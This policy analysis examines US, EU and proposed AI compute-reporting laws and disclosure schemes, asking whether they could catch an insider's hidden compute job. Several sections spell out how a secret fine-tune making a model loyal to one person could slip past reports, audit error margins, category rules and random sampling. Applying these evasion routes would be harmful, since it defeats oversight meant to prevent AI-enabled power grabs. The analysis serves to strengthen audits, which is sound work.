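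New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Hochul signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments brought it closer to California's SB 53. Large developers will have to send the state quarterly summaries of risk from internal use, as in California, and report safety incidents within 72 hours. Kwon and Casper found the same weaknesses in both laws. In particular, both require developers to review their risk assessments before "extensive" internal use, but neither explains how much use is extensive.

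New York adds a register of large developers. Before developing or operating a frontier model in the state, a large developer must file a statement with an office in the Department of Financial Services, and renew it every two years. From these statements, officials can learn which companies to watch, but not which models those companies run internally. Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) lists two other differences: New York can fine repeat offenders up to $3 million, and its regulators can write detailed rules. The regulators might be able to use their rulemaking power to ask for better evidence without a new law.

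KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* reports that Illinois, which passed its own law in July 2026, also requires large developers to have an independent audit every year. This is an advance on the other two states' laws. But the audit checks compliance with the law, so an auditor would not have to add up the developer's GPU-hours unless the law or the developer's own framework required it.

Congress has not passed an equivalent. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill introduced in September 2025, would let the Department of Energy demand a developer's code, training data and weights, which is far more than any state can get. It would ban the deployment of a model that doesn't comply and fine violators at least $1 million a day. The bill defines deployment as letting people outside the company use the model, so the ban wouldn't affect a model kept inside the company. The fines could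 still apply to such a model, because they also cover a developer that breaches its duty to take part, but officials would first have to discover the breach. Kwon and Casper conclude that a company could keep a powerful model to itself for years without officials finding out. The bill will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027, unless it passes first.

The state laws may not last either. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that the federal government has actively opposed state rules for frontier AI, and SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it.

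### How a developer could comply and still host a hidden job

The table compares the main rules.

| Rule | Trigger | What developers report, to whom and when | Penalty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | Model above 10²⁶ FLOP, or cluster above 10²⁰ operations a second | Training, security and test results, or the cluster's location and capacity, to the Commerce Department on an ongoing basis | None in the order itself | Revoked in January 2025 |
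| EU AI Act | Model above 10²⁵ FLOP | Notice to the Commission within two weeks; training compute on request | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Model above 10²⁶ FLOP, with extra duties above $500 million in revenue | Summaries of internal risk to the Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months; incidents within 15 days | Up to $1 million per violation | In force |
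| New York's RAISE Act | Similar to California's | Registration every two years, quarterly summaries of internal risk, and incidents within 72 hours, to the Department of Financial Services | Up to $3 million for repeat violations | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Federal AI Risk Evaluation Act | Model above 10²⁶ FLOP | Code, data and weights to the Department of Energy on request | Ban on deployment, and fines of at least $1 million a day | Bill |

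All these rules start from a model or cluster that the developer has identified. To find a hidden job, somebody has to start from the developer's total capacity and account for how it was used. Kwon and Casper describe a related problem for regulators, who often need to know that a system exists before they can demand information about it.

Suppose the example developer has trained a model with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP and sells it in Europe and California. A research lead who is allowed to load the weights then secretly runs the 10²³ FLOP fine-tune, which makes a copy of the model loyal to them. The job uses 0.02% of the month's capacity.

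The developer notified the Commission about the original model on time. Its file gives the training compute to within 30%, and the fine-tune would change that figure by 0.03%. In California, it has published its framework and reported on the model at release. Every three months it sends an honest summary of the risks its safety team has assessed, but the team doesn't know about the fine-tune. SB 53 doesn't punish a statement made in good faith that was reasonable at the time.

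The secret copy counts as a frontier model in California because the law adds the compute used for fine-tuning to that of the original training run. But the developer must publish a report on a new version only when it makes that version available to others, and this copy has only one user. Nobody has been hurt, so the change to the weights isn't a reportable incident. The job therefore remains hidden even though every document the developer has filed is complete and correct.

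The outcome would be different if the company had promised in its framework to check every job that loads its strongest model. SB 53 penalises a large developer for breaking its own framework, so such a developer could make compute accounting legally binding by writing it into the framework. The developer could later remove the promise, but it would have to publish the change and justify it within 30 days.

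If the hidden job belonged to the chief executive, who also approved the summaries, the good-faith defence would probably fail. The company would then be breaking the law, but the summaries would not show it.

Much larger jobs can also fall outside the reporting rules. A new model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP isn't a frontier model under California law, although training it would take 17% of the example developer's capacity for a month. Better training methods make the thresholds easier to avoid. *Beyond FLOPs* (2026) gives the example of Griffin, a Google DeepMind design that performed about as well as standard models after training on less than a sixth as many tokens. By the six-operations rule, a model of the same size would need less than a sixth of the compute, so an insider with a method that efficient could match a 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP model and stay below California's threshold.

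### The constitutional objection to asking for more

Governments could require complete compute accounts, but in the United States the Constitution may limit how much detail they can demand. *Compute Monitoring* argues that the government can probably require objective figures, such as how much processing power a customer used and for how long. It argues that more intrusive demands, such as reading a customer's data or judging whether a model is dangerous, could violate the Fourth and First Amendments.

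The Fourth Amendment, which bans unreasonable searches, restrains the government and those acting for it. A cloud company that examines a customer's data for its own business reasons isn't carrying out a government search, but it might be if a law required it to look. The article draws on cases about images of child abuse, including *United States v. Miller*, in which a federal appeals court held that Google wasn't acting for the government because the law required it to report images it knew about but not to scan for them. By the same reasoning, the 2024 cloud proposal would probably have been acceptable, since it applied only to training runs that a cloud company already knew about. A duty to inspect customers' training data would be much riskier legally.

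The Fourth Amendment applies only if the customer also has a reasonable expectation of privacy. Courts haven't settled whether people have one in data stored in the cloud. The article argues that encrypting data creates this expectation, as locking a briefcase does, and that cloud companies reinforce it by selling services designed to keep out even their own staff. The legal scholar Orin Kerr disagrees that encryption creates it. Usage figures have weaker protection than encrypted content because the customer has shared them with the cloud company.

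Cloud companies are the ones who could make the First Amendment argument, since it concerns what the government can force them to say. Requiring them to report routine figures is probably acceptable. The article argues that requiring a company to give its opinion of a customer's model is more of a problem, and that forcing it to write software to decrypt customers' data would be compelled speech.

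A monthly report of capacity, idle time, logged jobs and the residual fits easily among the objective figures. Datasets and transcripts don't, and a job's purpose is somewhere in between. A government could most safely demand the totals, which could reveal a secret 10²⁶ FLOP run but not a small fine-tune or the misuse of an existing model.

The objection is weaker where no cloud company has to search a customer's files. The Fourth Amendment doesn't stop a board from reading every transcript of its own company's jobs, because the board is not the government. Officials could also seek a warrant for the detailed records once they had grounds for suspicion. A large residual might help provide those grounds, but evidence of a small job would more likely come from a whistleblower.

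## Disclosure to auditors, regulators and the public

No current law requires AI developers to report their total GPU-hours to anyone outside the company. Two papers from November 2026 propose that developers do so in verified compute allocation disclosures (VCAD). Lifland argued for these reports on 10 November, and Dean and Larsen published a method a week later.

All three call for the reports in order to slow AI development. A company would spend less of its compute on making models more capable and more on customers and safety research, and the reports would let competitors and the public check that it had. In Dean and Larsen's illustration, work on capabilities falls from 66% of compute to 20%, while serving customers rises to 51%. They roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay by a year an "intelligence explosion", a rapid rise in AI's abilities once AI does most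 of the research that improves it. The design is less suited to catching a disloyal executive.

### From the job log to a published report

Once a company has logged its jobs, AI classifiers and human reviewers would sort them into capabilities work and everything else. Dean and Larsen count any compute that makes AI more capable as capabilities work, even if it also makes AI safer. This includes experiments on algorithms and data, training stronger models, and the inference that supports either. The company would then estimate its idle time and publish its totals. Their sample report looks like this:

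| Use | Share of compute |
|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% |
| Customer work that feeds back into training | 2% |
| Safeguards, meaning monitors that check for misuse | 4% |
| Capabilities research | 64% |
| Other research | 4% |
| Idle | 7% |

The 2% also counts as capabilities work, which is how the total reaches 66%.

The company might publish a report every two weeks that explains the method, estimates the error, lists any discrepancies the auditor couldn't resolve, and gives the ratios used to convert between chips. The report would also describe about 30 randomly chosen projects other than capabilities research, so that readers could judge whether the "safety" work looked like safety work. A third-party auditor would verify the whole report.

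Dean and Larsen want false reports to have consequences. They would first make the disclosure part of the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires, then move it as soon as possible into financial disclosures or a regulation with real penalties. Moving it quickly makes sense because SB 53's maximum fine is so small.

Lifland considers publication desirable but not essential, because the auditor's verification provides most of the benefit. Publication has an extra advantage against an insider because everyone can see when a fortnightly report is missing.

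### What an error of 6% would allow

Dean and Larsen don't think their basic method could verify a slowdown, because a company under pressure to slow down would have strong reasons to cheat. They argue that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6% even then.

That figure depends on auditors succeeding at two tasks that Lifland sets out. They have to confirm that the compute they can see was used as the company claims, and rule out compute they can't see. Dean and Larsen list seven ways to defeat the reports, including doing research on another company's chips and misclassifying capabilities work.

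The 6% figure is a prediction about a system nobody has built, so it deserves much less trust than a measured error rate. The physical evidence covered earlier suggests it would be hard to achieve. In experiments on A100 chips, an energy reading limited hidden work to about 6% of capacity only under very favourable assumptions, so auditors would need several other kinds of evidence too. Dean and Larsen published quickly because they consider the matter urgent, and they aren't very confident in any given detail. Lifland has medium confidence in the broader argument.

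If the error means six percentage points of all compute, the reports could still serve their purpose. A company that reported 15% for capabilities might be using 21%, but that would still be far below 66%.

An error of six percentage points is large enough to hide an insider's project. The developer with 500,000 chips has 168 million GPU-hours in two weeks, and 6% of that is about 10 million, enough for a run of nearly 1.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The one-month 10²⁵ FLOP run takes 1.9% of capacity and would fit within the error. The 10²³ FLOP fine-tune takes 0.04% of capacity over the two weeks, which is smaller than even the rounding error. Only the 10²⁶ FLOP run, at 19%, would be too large to miss if someone left it out of the log.

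### Where an insider's project would appear

The sample report has no row for unexplained compute. Dean and Larsen count all research as capabilities research unless the company can show that it is something else, so a job with a doubtful purpose would normally go in that category. This rule makes sense for slowing AI, because a company gains nothing by leaving a job unexplained. But it also makes it easier for an insider to hide a job, since capabilities research is by far the largest category and nobody has to justify what is in it.

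The random project descriptions have the same gap. Suppose an insider files the 10²³ FLOP fine-tune as safety research. Research outside capabilities takes 4% of the fortnight, or 6.72 million GPU-hours, and the fine-tune uses 69,000 of them. If the company draws jobs in proportion to their compute, the chance that 30 draws include the fine-tune is:

1 − (1 − 69,000 ÷ 6,720,000)³⁰ ≈ 27%

That is far better than the 0.6% chance from 30 draws across all the developer's capacity. But if the insider files the job as capabilities research, the chance is zero. The auditor should therefore draw a second sample from capabilities projects and keep the descriptions confidential, since publishing them would reveal the company's best research.

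Even if a job is selected for review, a short description might not reveal a problem with it. For example, "Training a model to refuse requests for malware" sounds fine to a reader who can't see the dataset.

Percentages can also be correct when the total is wrong. If the company has 20,000 chips that aren't on its list, it can leave them out of both the work and the capacity without changing any share in the table. Dean and Larsen's list of what to publish doesn't include total capacity. Adding it would let suppliers, investors and staff recognise a false total.

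The reports would be even less useful for detecting misuse of an existing model. Dean and Larsen define a category for internal inference but don't give it a row in the sample. A separate row would help only a little, because the 50 chips that can run 1,000 agents are just 0.01% of the example developer's capacity.

An audit could be more effective if it also checked which models the jobs used. Lifland gives the example of a rule that a company must wait before using a new model internally. To verify compliance, auditors would have to check that no internal job was running the restricted model, and that nobody was using customer access to do research and bringing the results back in. The same checks could catch an executive using a model before its approval, however little compute it took.

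Dean and Larsen acknowledge that executives might deceive the auditor, and that employees might conspire without the leadership's knowledge. If a few researchers are hiding a job from the company, the chief executive may sign a false report in good faith, and would probably help the auditor correct it. A chief executive who was hiding the job would have to sign a new false report every two weeks, and each one would be evidence if the scheme were discovered.

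### Anthropic's figures and OpenAI's pledge

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports Anthropic's published estimates that safety work took about 6% of its compute for AI research and development from 13 to 20 July 2026, and AI-driven research about 12%.

Park (2026), in *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개*, a Korean summary of the same figures, instead reads the 12% as safety's share of the compute used for AI-led research. On the first reading, AI leads a small part of the research by compute. On the second, the figure doesn't show how large that part is, only that safety's share of it is twice safety's share of research in general. The definitions need to be printed beside the number, because careful readers can otherwise disagree this much about what it means.

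Anthropic's method uses a classifier to sort work into categories. According to Park, an outside check requires publishing the category definitions with the figures and re-running the classifier on a random sample. Re-running it would show whether Anthropic had applied its method consistently. But the classifier would repeat its mistakes, so an independent reviewer should also label part of the sample by hand. Neither check would find a job missing from the records.

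The estimate also covers only one week, which may not have been typical. It gives shares of research compute but not the total, so readers can't work out how many GPU-hours went to safety.

Suppose the example developer published the same figure and spent half its compute, or 42 million GPU-hours a week, on research. Recording the 10²³ FLOP fine-tune as safety work would raise the safety share from 6% to about 6.2%, so the published figure would still be "about 6%".

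Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams. They would verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor figures such as these. Their access would be much more useful than the figures themselves, provided they could investigate an unusual compute job without its owner's permission. Anthropic also expects the compute shares to change if companies agree to slow down. EconoTimes mentions that Anthropic might use the shares to reserve compute for safety work and to limit how much is available to AI research agents.

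OpenAI made a more ambitious promise in July 2023, when it pledged 20% of the compute it had secured by then, over the next four years, to the problem of controlling AI much smarter than people. Fortune reported in May 2024 that the team responsible had never received that much. The public couldn't check the pledge or Fortune's report, because OpenAI hadn't published how much compute it had secured, which work would count towards the 20%, or how much the team had used.

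OpenAI promised safety work 20% of the compute it had secured "to date", so it could have kept that promise in full while safety's share of its compute shrank. If its fleet quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, as Epoch AI estimates, 20% of the fleet before that growth would be only about 1.3% of the fleet after it. Anthropic's 6% is smaller, but Anthropic gives a date and says what total the percentage refers to. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because Anthropic's is a share of research compute and OpenAI's is a share of all the compute it had secured.

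### Arguments over what counts as safety research

A lot of research makes models both safer and more useful. If a model follows instructions more reliably, it is less likely to do something its user didn't want, but customers will also pay more for it. A classifier that spots dangerous content can block a criminal's request or clean the training data for the next model.

A cap on capabilities work would give companies a strong reason to label that work as safety research, since each GPU-hour they relabel would free another for capabilities work under the cap. Even without a cap, a large safety share looks good to regulators and potential hires.

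*How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) proposes a definition meant to ensure that limits on capabilities work slow AI progress even if companies adjust or reframe what they do to avoid the label. The definition is also meant to let reasonable experts agree on whether a project counts as a capabilities activity, even if they disagree about how much it helps capabilities.

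The simplest definition would count everything an AI company does as capabilities work. Westover and Sheffield think a more complicated definition may be worth accepting, so that companies can use their remaining compute for safety. They would also exempt some product work, partly because outside access to models spreads power and shows more people what the models can do. If auditors found the exemptions too hard to judge, companies could lose those for narrow safety work, narrow product development, or both. In doubtful cases, Westover and Sheffield would rather count too much work as capabilities than too little.

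Westover and Sheffield treat jobs that need little compute as negligible. This is reasonable for their purpose, because a small job rarely changes the speed of AI development by much. In a search for insiders, the same assumption would be a serious mistake, because it would dismiss the fine-tune, which uses 0.02% of a month's capacity.

The distinction between capabilities and safety is also less useful for that search, because making a model loyal to one person may not make it more capable. An auditor could correctly classify the job as something other than capabilities work and still miss what was wrong with it. It is easier to ask which weights the job loaded, which data it used, where it saved the result and who approved it. These questions have factual answers that a company can't change by moving the job to another category.

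### Other proposals for disclosure

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno et al., 2026) proposes that developers disclose information about the capabilities, uses, safeguards and governance of the models they use on their own research and infrastructure, whether or not those models are also available to the public. The main compute figure they would disclose is the share of internal inference that runs on these models, averaged over the month before publication.

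Disclosing the share of compute that a company uses internally would help outsiders judge how capable its models are, because a model can do more when it has more compute. A shift towards internal use would also be a sign that AI was automating more research. But disclosure could reveal the company's strategy or give competitors early notice of a large training run, and it might push them to speed up their own research.

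Charnock and colleagues would therefore have developers publish only summaries. If a figure is hard to summarise, such as GPU-hours, or might make companies race harder, the developer would give it to third parties under a confidentiality agreement or to a regulator in a private report. They suggest a short delay before releasing some other sensitive details, such as how an internal model is related to the company's public ones. A delay would also suit compute shares. A regulator could receive each report immediately and the public three months later, when a competitor would learn less from it.

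Some of the other items on their list are better suited to catching insiders than the compute share. Developers would disclose roughly how many employees can use each internal model and how senior they are, which uses the company prohibits, and what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. If a company disclosed that 40 researchers could use a model, for safety testing only, and the usage log showed the chief executive running hundreds of agents on it, an auditor would have a clear contradiction to investigate.

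In October 2026, the group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed a framework that would require companies to disclose how they use AI to develop new models, and would give Washington a closer look at AI's role in that work (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*). This overlaps with the AI-led research that Anthropic is trying to measure. The framework would cover the kind of work an insider does when using AI to poison a training run, but not using the same AI to hack a ministry, because that isn't model development.

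### What each recipient needs

Auditors, regulators and the public can all use compute accounts, but they need different amounts of detail. The table shows how much detail each could reasonably receive when the aim is to catch an insider.

| Recipient | Useful detail | Trade secrets it exposes | Access needed to test it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auditor | Every job, its approval, the weights it loaded, usage records and supplier invoices | Nearly all of the company's research | Original logs, staff, suppliers, and the right to choose jobs to re-run |
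| Regulator | Monthly GPU-hours by cluster and use, the residual, unresolved cases, and who can use unreleased models | The balance between research and products, and the timing of large training runs | The auditor's evidence, and the power to question suppliers and demand records |
| Public | Total capacity, broad shares, the residual, the error range and the number of unresolved cases | Broad strategy, and perhaps the start of a large run | Outside estimates, supplier filings and the auditor's published opinion |

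Only the auditor could find the fine-tune from these records. The regulator's copy is still useful because the company can't withdraw it, so an executive who later changed the figures would have to explain why two versions existed. A regulator could also compare several developers and ask why one had a residual three times as large as the others'.

Giving information to a government is also risky, because a head of state is one of the people who might use AI to seize power. A list of a company's most capable unreleased models and the people who control them would help such a leader decide whom to pressure. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that rules based on risk assessments are less robust to a malicious or incompetent government because the assessments are subjective. Totals in GPU-hours leave officials less room for judgement. Sending these totals to legislators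 from all major parties, as Forethought recommends, would make them harder to conceal.

The public can check the disclosed figures only roughly. Epoch AI estimates the compute each developer uses, including rented chips, which is the right quantity to compare with a disclosure. But its two estimates for OpenAI at the end of 2025, one based on power and the other on spending, differ by about 100,000 H100-equivalents. That many chips supply 72 million GPU-hours in a month, slightly more than the 10²⁶ FLOP run needs. The public might therefore detect that a company had left out a fifth of its fleet, but not a twentieth.

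### Confidential access in practice

Outside reviewers have already worked with a developer's confidential data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR found that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that Anthropic supplied internal data over about 11 weeks, from mid-August to late October, and that the evaluators also interviewed employees. METR doesn't accept payment for this work, although AI companies give it access to their models.

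Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't already public, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it meant the redactions to remove information that could speed up other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose that there were redactions, and say whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

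The reviewers still disagreed with the company under this arrangement. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), they agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

A compute auditor could work on similar terms, with a few changes. METR was studying the pace of research at a company that had invited it in, and its main worry would have been a misleading average. An auditor looking for an insider has to assume that someone may be removing the one entry that matters. The company should therefore be allowed to redact only the published version. The board committee and the regulator should get the auditor's full findings, and nobody whose projects or requests appear in the evidence should decide what to redact.

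Technology might eventually reduce how much information auditors must be trusted with. Cankaya's design for verifying treaties includes a closed environment that examines the evidence and produces a disclosure in a format both sides agreed in advance. Both sides have to trust this environment, the inspector for accuracy and the developer for confidentiality. An inspector could learn, for example, whether any job outside ten named projects loaded a particular model, without seeing any experiments. But someone would still have to know which questions to ask, and auditors usually learn that by looking through the log.
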